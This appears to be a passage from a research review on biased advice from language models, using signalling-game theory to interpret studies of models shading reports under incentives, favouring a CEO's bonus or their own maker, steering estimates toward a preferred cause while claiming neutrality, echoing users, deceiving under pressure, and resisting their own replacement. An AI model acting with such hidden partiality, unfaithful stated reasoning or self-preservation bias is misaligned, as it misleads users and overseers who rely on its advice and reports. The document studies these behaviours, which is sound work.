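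The program that counted cells had a separate fault. It fitted a series of steps to the data and applied a penalty of 5.3 for each extra step. With 200 states, a second step improves the fit by about 12.5, but a third improves it by only about 2.3, which is less than the penalty. The program could therefore never find more than two cells, even if a sender followed the seven-cell equilibrium perfectly. At a bias of 0.12 the best equilibrium does have two cells, so the error would have looked like confirmation of the theory. The researchers replaced the penalty and tested the new version on artificial senders with known numbers of cells.

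### When the receiver doesn't know the offset

A receiver can subtract a constant offset only if they know its size. Suppose a model reports the true state in most contexts but adds 0.12 in one rare context, which the receiver can't recognise. A report of 0.62 could then mean that the state is 0.62 or 0.50. If the rare context makes up a tenth of cases, the receiver has these options, ignoring states close to 0 or 1.

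| What the receiver knows | Action after a report of 0.62 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Which context applies | 0.62 or 0.50, as appropriate | 0 |
| Only how common the rare context is | 0.608 | 0.00130 |
| Nothing about the offset | 0.62 | 0.00144 |

Knowing how often the model exaggerates helps little. Subtracting the average offset removes a share of the loss equal to the frequency of the rare context. That share is only a tenth here, and it would be 1 per cent if the context arose once in a hundred cases.

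If errors in the rare context are a hundred times as harmful as errors in the ordinary one, the receiver should subtract about 0.11 from every report. This cuts the weighted loss from 0.144 to 0.012, but the receiver is then wrong by 0.11 in every ordinary case, where the report was exact.

The model's reports are still useful to the receiver in the rare context. A receiver who takes them at face value is off by only 0.12, for a loss of 0.0144 in those cases, compared with 0.0833 under babbling. This depends on the exaggeration staying small and regular. If the model gave the same reassuring number in every rare case, like the inspector who always reports "safe", the receiver could learn nothing about the truth from its reports in those cases.

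If the offset varies with the state instead, a receiver who knows the bias function can work out the state from the report as long as θ + b(θ) always rises with θ. This condition fails in the earlier example, where an upward bias of 0.2 stops at 0.6, because states 0.59 and 0.79 would lead to the same report.

### A bias that changes from scene to scene

No published experiment appears to have given a language model a bias that varies with the state. The closest, *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026), varies the direction of a bias but keeps its size constant. Four small models that can read images reported the position of a red circle, on a scale from 0 to 20, to a client who could not see the scene and always moved to the reported number. In the main test, the prompt offered the highest simulated payment if the client ended up exactly three units from the circle, to the left in half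 the scenes and to the right in the other half.

When the prompt stated the circle's position in words, three of the four models reported the paid number in all 120 scenes. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did so in only 19. A report of 10 from one of the first three could mean that the circle was at 7 or at 13. Because the two directions were equally common, the average offset was zero, and a client who knew only the average could not have used it to correct the reports.

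Hasani Balyani then added a sentence saying that the client wanted the true position. The same three models still shifted every report. The wording of the payment mattered much more for one of them, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which shifted between 7 and 120 of its 120 reports across five paraphrases. A test with a single wording could therefore have suggested that the incentive almost never changes this model's reports, or that it always does.

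Exaggeration was also less regular when the model had to read the position from a picture. Qwen2.5-VL 3B identified the position correctly in all 120 pictures when no payment was involved, but with a payment it reported the paid number in only 87. Another 20 reports were true, and the remaining 13 missed both numbers in various ways. When the model wrote down its reading before its report, the reading was correct every time, and the report was shifted in 117 cases. A principal who could see both numbers could learn the true position without knowing the bias. But the prompt said that only the report would reach the client, so the experiment doesn't show whether the readings would have been as truthful if the prompt had said the client would see them too.

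Other incentives may not shift reports by a fixed amount. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models reported their confidence in an answer, and a system selected the most confident. Rewarding agents for being selected raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8 per cent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Also rewarding accurate confidence cut the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed. Subtracting the average increase would recover each agent's original confidence only if all agents had inflated it by the same amount.

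### Language models as receivers

The receiver may also be a language model, such as an assistant that reads product recommendations for its user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether such receivers discount biased advice. They varied how close the adviser was to the listener and how much the adviser stood to gain, and told the models both. Models without extended reasoning responded much as a rational listener would, with correlations above 0.78 between their responses and the rational listener's. The correlations for reasoning models were lower, from 0.32 to 0.72.

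The models did far worse on 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, where their responses had a correlation below 0.2 with the rational response. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the drop to distracting details, and found that prompting the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped considerably. Like the small investors who took analysts' recommendations literally, the models had information about the relevant incentive but made little use of it.

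### A bias in the prompt and a bias from training

The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* never learned how the receiver had responded, so nothing prompted them to exaggerate more once the receiver began to subtract the bias. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that does get this feedback. The sender is a simple learning program, not a language model, and keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state. The receiver always knows the sender's current reporting strategy.

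Calvano and colleagues proved that, with a constant bias above a small threshold, the program never settles on any equilibrium of the game. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it used one or more shared messages for the highest states. In each lower state, the sender learned to copy the message of a higher state, which changed that message's meaning and led to another round of copying. The messages were still informative enough to leave both sides better off than in the best equilibrium.

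This result requires a receiver who keeps up with the changing language. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would be less informative, and might even collapse into babbling, if the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender. A principal who measures a model's offset once and keeps subtracting the same amount would be such a receiver.

The language-model experiments give only limited evidence about biases that a model acquires in training. The payments were nominal, and the researchers stated the exact size of the bias in the prompt. *Truthful AI Advisors* also tested only upward biases and messages that were nearly all numbers. Much real advice is in prose, and a user who reads that a product is "generally reliable" has no figure to adjust for bias. Models can also favour an interest that the prompt merely mentions. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), some offered a chief executive's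 bonus as a business reason for their advice.

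## Language models whose advice tilts in some situations

*Loyalty Capture* measured how far eight models' advice on a fictional company's spending changed when the researchers varied whom the model reported to and whether the chief executive's bonus was at risk. The researchers told the models to be objective and to consider long-term value as well as short-term results, and did not tell them to favour the chief executive. Other researchers have used the same method to test whether models favour the companies that built them, causes they approve of or their own opinions.

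### A supervisor's bonus

The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income, the profit from the company's normal business, reached $9.8 million. In half of the 5,757 trials, projected operating income was $9.84 million, enough for the bonus. In the other half it was $9.77 million, and the company could close the gap by cutting a research programme or postponing a marketing campaign. Two sentences in the prompt made the model accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

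A projected shortfall raised the recommended cut by 8.1 per cent of the budget when the model reported to the chief executive, 3.5 per cent when it reported to the board and 4.3 per cent when it reported to the auditor. Cutting more after a shortfall may be reasonable, so the evidence of loyalty is the 3.8-point gap between the chief executive and the auditor. That evidence is weak, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.1 to 8.6 points. The reported p-value of 0.065 comes from a test that counts only differences in the expected direction, and a test that counts both directions gives 0.129.

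As a placebo test, the models also advised on buying equipment, which would not affect operating income. The projected shortfall had no detectable effect on that advice, regardless of whom the model reported to. The shortfall therefore changed the models' advice only where that advice could help reach the target.

A follow-up with four models gives stronger evidence. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. A projected miss raised cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's, and the first increase was larger in all four models. However, a projected miss also raised cuts by 13.6 points when the target was the company's own earnings forecast and nobody's bonus depended on it. The models may be treating the chief executive's target as the company's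 rather than favoring the chief executive's income, though the advice would be just as biased.

Some models recommended a research budget that would save exactly enough to reach the bonus target. Funding the programme at $45,000 instead of $75,000 would save the missing $30,000. Models reporting to the chief executive recommended $45,000 in 30 of 320 trials with this shortfall, and in none when the target was safe. Models reporting to the auditor did so in 13 of 320 trials with the same shortfall.

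With the chief executive as supervisor, five of the eight models raised their cuts by 9.5 to 18.8 points, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant increase. After pilot tests, the researchers chose some models they expected to respond strongly and others they expected to respond weakly, so the average does not describe language models in general. Most of the eight are also well behind the current generation. Even the figures for single models are uncertain, since o4-mini's response was −0.4 points in April and 7.9 points in the July follow-up.

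Naming the conflict helped more than asking the models to look for one. When the prompt described the bonus as a conflict that must not influence the recommendation, the effect of a projected miss fell from 9.7 to 1.9 points in four models. An instruction to identify any conflicts of interest before recommending reduced the effect by only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. However, a principal can name the conflict only if they already know what it is.

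### The company that made the model

Some real models are partial to their makers, like the hypothetical assistant that plays down faults in its maker's product. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked each model to discuss the stories in various ways, such as by advising the user whether to change their dealings with the company. Other models scored how favourable each response was, without being told which model had written it.

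Finke and Casper used a preregistered method to adjust for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was to companies in general. On their scale, 0 means a model treats its own company like any other, and 1 means it is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the rest.

| Company | Partiality of its models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
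| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A user could not detect biases of this size from a few conversations. Claude models disclosed their conflict of interest in only a small share of responses. At each of the four companies with biased models, the newest model was the least biased. The experiment does not show whether the companies intended the bias. The company averages also do not show whether models play down serious controversies more than minor ones, as the assistant in the example did.

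A company's name can also affect answers to questions that are not about the company. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user mention a possible investment in an AI company and ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities for Google.

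Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also gave answers that favoured Anthropic when the user asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models, and the company appeared only as a tag at the end of someone's tweet. A model couldn't defend these answers by saying that the user wanted to know about a particular investment, as it could for the previous question.

In a third test, the user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper that Claude Fable 5 cited was on how employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull offer look better. It appeared in 50 per cent of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the user already worked there. Claude's summaries also made the same paper sound more favourable to leaving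 when the offer came from Anthropic, scoring an average of 60 out of 100, compared with 53 when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Each citation was relevant, so a user who checked them all would have found nothing wrong.

Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55 per cent of its responses when Anthropic was making the offer, and in 6 per cent when Anthropic was the current employer. Most of the other models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Even Fable 5's disclosure was incomplete, because disclosing a conflict does not tell the user which way the reading list is biased, or by how much.

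Coding agents showed a similar preference when they graded answers. Betley and colleagues took answers from one model and randomly labelled each as the work of one of four models. On mathematical proofs, the agent Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37 per cent of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26 per cent of the time. OpenAI's agent, Codex, treated those two labels equally on the proofs but favoured GPT-4o on general questions. Neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced its grades. An instruction to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Specifying exactly which columns to load removed it in both.

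OpenAI's models were slightly partial in Finke and Casper's study, neutral about the AI bubble and the job offer, and partial again when grading one of the two sets of answers. The studies used different versions of the models, which may explain part of the variation, but impartiality on one kind of question is still weak evidence of impartiality on another. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so their results may make Claude look worse than its competitors.

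### A good cause

The largest effects in *Value Leakage* came from an artificial task in which the user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user then mentioned a bet with a friend under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side half the time.

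Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always landing on the good side, so they landed on the good side about 90 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the leading models, 0.16, and landed on the good side about 58 per cent of the time. A low score may mean that a model is better at keeping its preferences out of its estimates, or that it has a weaker preference about the donation.

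The models also differed in how openly they did this. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good side. Claude models repeatedly said they were ignoring the bet while revising their assumptions until the estimate crossed the threshold. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots, called 48 million and then 41 million its honest answer, and settled on 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million. Betley and colleagues cannot tell whether such a model is dishonest or unaware of what it is doing, but a user who relies on the stated reasoning is misled either way.

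Models' preferences even affected choices that were supposed to be random. Betley and colleagues asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, then in separate conversations to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. The correlation between GPT-5.5's ratings and how often it picked each activity was 0.82. Access to a clock, which could supply random digits, reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often chose how to interpret the digits after seeing them. A coin-flipping tool, whose results have a usual interpretation and so leave less room for choice, reduced it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when set to reason for as long as possible.

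### The model's own opinions

Many requests for advice have no correct answer. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, a user leaning towards one side or the other asked for help.

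Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive numbers for support of the adviser's own side. The average of the scores for the two kinds of user measures how strongly the model favours its own opinion, and half the difference between those scores measures how far it follows the user. A model that always argues its own side at full strength scores 4 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while one that always agrees with the user scores 0 on the first and 4 on the second.

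The table gives these scores for public policy, when the user asked for help thinking a question through. The last column covers all five subjects and shows how often a reply that one-sidedly criticised the user's position also presented a view as the model's own.

| Model | Pull towards its own side | Pull towards the user's side | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that disclose a view |
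|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

When a user asks Ministral about public policy, it mostly repeats the user's own opinion. A user learns nothing new from a reply that depends only on what they already think, even if it feels helpful. Sonnet and Muse usually decline to give a verdict. Grok answers "No" when asked whether student debt should be cancelled, whichever way the user leans.

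How far the advice tilts depends even more on the subject than on the model. Every model favoured its own side more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy. When the user personally faced the decision, rather than passing on someone else's question, the models followed the user's view less but favoured their own side about as strongly. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the higher stakes of a real decision explain this, but they did not vary the stakes separately.

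Pooled across the models, 85 per cent of critical replies did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. This figure probably overstates how often that view is hidden from users. Grok's flat "No" counts as undisclosed because Grok does not present it as an opinion, yet the disagreement is obvious. Disagreement is harder to see when a model promises to test the user's view and then tests one side harder. Models criticised the user's position in 46 per cent of replies when they privately disagreed with it, and in 16 per cent when they agreed. A user who initially thought agreement and disagreement equally likely should therefore take a critical reply to mean about a 74 per cent chance of disagreement, but few users know the rates needed to make that inference.

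A model's internal activity can reveal an opinion that its replies do not. Ministral follows the user almost completely on policy, but a simple classifier trained on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, identified the model's own side with 88 per cent accuracy. A baseline guess was 53 per cent accurate. Pradhan and colleagues then altered the activations during replies to push against each model's own opinion, which reversed the advice in two of the three models whose internals they could access. At full strength, this garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a weaker push left nearly all of them readable and moved the advice in the same direction.

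### What an average shift leaves open

These experiments support one assumption behind the bias function b(θ), that the same adviser can have different biases in different situations. In *Loyalty Capture*, the bias is larger when projected income falls just short of the target than when it is just above. In *Value Leakage*, the bias depends on which company the user names. The opinion study fits the theory less well because, without a correct answer, there is no agreed ideal action for the receiver. The pull towards the model's side therefore measures influence rather than error.

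The same average shift in advice can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the gap of 3.8 points between the chief executive and the auditor is real, and the recommendations would otherwise be right. If every recommendation moves by 0.038 on a scale from full funding to a complete cut, the average squared error is 0.0014. If 3.8 per cent of recommendations switch from full funding to a complete cut and the rest stay the same, the average shift is the same, but the average squared error is 0.038, about 26 times as large. A receiver who knew the size of the bias could subtract the uniform shift, but could not tell which recommendations had switched. The cluster of recommendations at exactly $45,000 suggests that the actual shift is not uniform.

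The tilt's effect on the information in the advice is also unknown. The main trials kept the merits of each investment fixed, and the forecasting questions had one unknown answer each, so neither shows how closely a biased model's advice still follows the facts. The experiments with stated biases could measure this because the researchers varied the true state. In the newer studies, no one acted on the advice and learned to discount it, so the results do not show whether models would settle into the vague reports that equilibrium theory predicts.

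In many of these cases, the user can see the context. Someone who asks Claude about a job at Anthropic knows who made Claude and can be sceptical. But Betley and colleagues point out that a model may also come across biasing information in a code base or in stored notes about the user. The user may then not know that the answer involves a conflict of interest.

### From ordinary questions to important ones

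An adviser's ordinary answers may not reveal a bias that affects its advice only in some situations. Language models could be more predictable, because the same training shapes their answers in every context. If models that behave well in ordinary cases also tend to behave well in important ones, a good record in ordinary cases is some evidence of how a model will behave in important ones. But there is little evidence that the two are linked, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

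General tests of honesty miss some of the biases described above. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe high overall honesty, with some exceptions. Yet the same models were biased in most of Betley and colleagues' tests. Similarly, a standard check for political bias is to have a model argue each side of an issue. All six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study could do this almost perfectly, but they behaved very differently when asked for advice.

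A bias in everyday advice need not extend to more serious matters either. Betley and colleagues also looked for cases in which a model's values led it to deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, and found no such effect in current models.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, gave 12 models professional dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security, each in a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. The relevant professional rule required the same action in both versions. The models chose that action 93.7 per cent of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4 per cent when they were low. Whether the model was advising or deciding made little difference.

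The average combines large changes in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 70B always told patients the truth about serious matters but did so only 8.8 per cent of the time about minor ones, although the duty of candour was the same. By contrast, ten of the 12 models protected medical confidentiality less well when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5 to 30 per cent. In both cases, the models disclosed more when more was at stake. Testing only minor cases would therefore underestimate Llama's honesty about serious matters and overestimate how well Gemma protects confidentiality when the stakes are high.

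Three language models judged the responses, and their scores agreed only modestly, though the overall gap between high and low stakes was similar under each judge. No doctors, lawyers or other professionals checked the scenarios. The stakes were only described in a prompt, as in every study covered here.

*Loyalty Capture* tests how the bias changes as bad advice becomes more expensive. The researchers told models that cutting a company's research programme would save $75,000, and varied the future value it would lose from $70,000 to $400,000. Across seven models, a projected miss raised cuts by 4.2 points more under the chief executive than under the auditor. At the highest cost alone, the difference was 4.8 points, but with so few trials it could have been chance. The main analysis found a larger overall difference of 7.8 points because the researchers excluded DeepSeek R1, which had responded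 strongly in the opposite direction, after seeing its results. The bias did not clearly fade as the cost of bad advice rose, but the data are too imprecise to show that it stayed the same.

An AI agent that is usually honest may deceive when given a reason to, so its ordinary record can be misleading. *DecepEval* (2026) compared how AI agents behaved under neutral instructions with how they behaved when the prompt added an inducement to deceive. In medicine, law and finance, the inducement raised the rate of deception by more than 50 points, to between 72 and 75 per cent, so the neutral rates were below 25 per cent. In software engineering, where tests can expose a false report, the rate rose from about 10 to 37 per cent.

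How often models deceive also depends on the kind of inducement. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software tasks, pressure raised the rate of what the researchers call active deception from 50 to 68 per cent, while a reward raised it only to 56 per cent. The reward made one model, GLM-5.2, less deceptive. Testing only with rewards would have revealed little about how these models behave under pressure.

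High-stakes advice can also change without favouring any particular interest. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 high-stakes scenarios and described the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. Across seven models, this changed the type of recommendation in 32.4 per cent of cases, although most changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than between yes and no. A study of bias in high-stakes advice therefore needs a comparison that changes the wording while keeping the interest the same.

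A model's advice can also depend on the user's emotions. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), users told six commercial models about hasty plans, such as leaving an office job to write full time on a side income of about $75 a month. Five of the models were more likely to endorse a plan when the user expressed emotion, even though the facts were the same. The sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change. A model that gives calm users sensible advice may therefore be least reliable for the people who most need an independent opinion.

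### Advice on the model's own replacement

A model may have a conflict of interest when it advises on its own replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models test results for two AI systems and asked whether the newer one should replace the older. The newer system was better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model answered once in the role of the system in use and once as its proposed successor. They measured bias by how often a model, given identical evidence, recommended keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second.

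The share of scenarios in which a model reversed its advice ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. It differed even between closely related versions, at 20 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 61 per cent for GPT-5.2. A model's good record may therefore be weak evidence about its next version. The bias was strongest when the two systems were less than two points apart. In those cases, biased models cited switching costs that the prompt had not mentioned, and dismissed the same costs when they played the successor.

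Keeping the old system can be sensible when the new one is only slightly better, and models with no role in the decision often recommended keeping it too. These neutral models switched their advice at a smaller improvement than models whose own place was at stake. But the prompt assigned the roles, so some models may have been playing a part rather than protecting themselves.

Migliarini and colleagues also tested whether the bias carries over to a more serious decision. In this version, the system in use was a known security risk that produced more malicious or vulnerable code than its successor. The table shows how often six models reversed their advice in each version.

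| Model | Ordinary upgrade | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.1% | 46.0% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.76, which Migliarini and colleagues describe as strong. This is the most direct evidence that a model's ordinary conduct predicts how it behaves when more is at stake. But with only six models, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.97, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Half of the models come from one family, and none is among today's strongest. For individual models, the two rates differed by as much as 18 points.

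More reasoning usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 70 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 38 per cent at its highest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) likewise found that models recommend deception less often when they reason first. A company that tests a model with long reasoning but deploys it with short reasoning could therefore underestimate the bias.

A low rate does not guarantee good advice either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real test results and asked models to answer as themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed at least half the time to be replaced by each challenger. One challenger was a version of GPT-5 that had scored 68.6 per cent on a science test on which Claude had scored 83.4 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Claude's low rate may reflect excessive deference. A company that followed such advice could replace a better system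 with a worse one.
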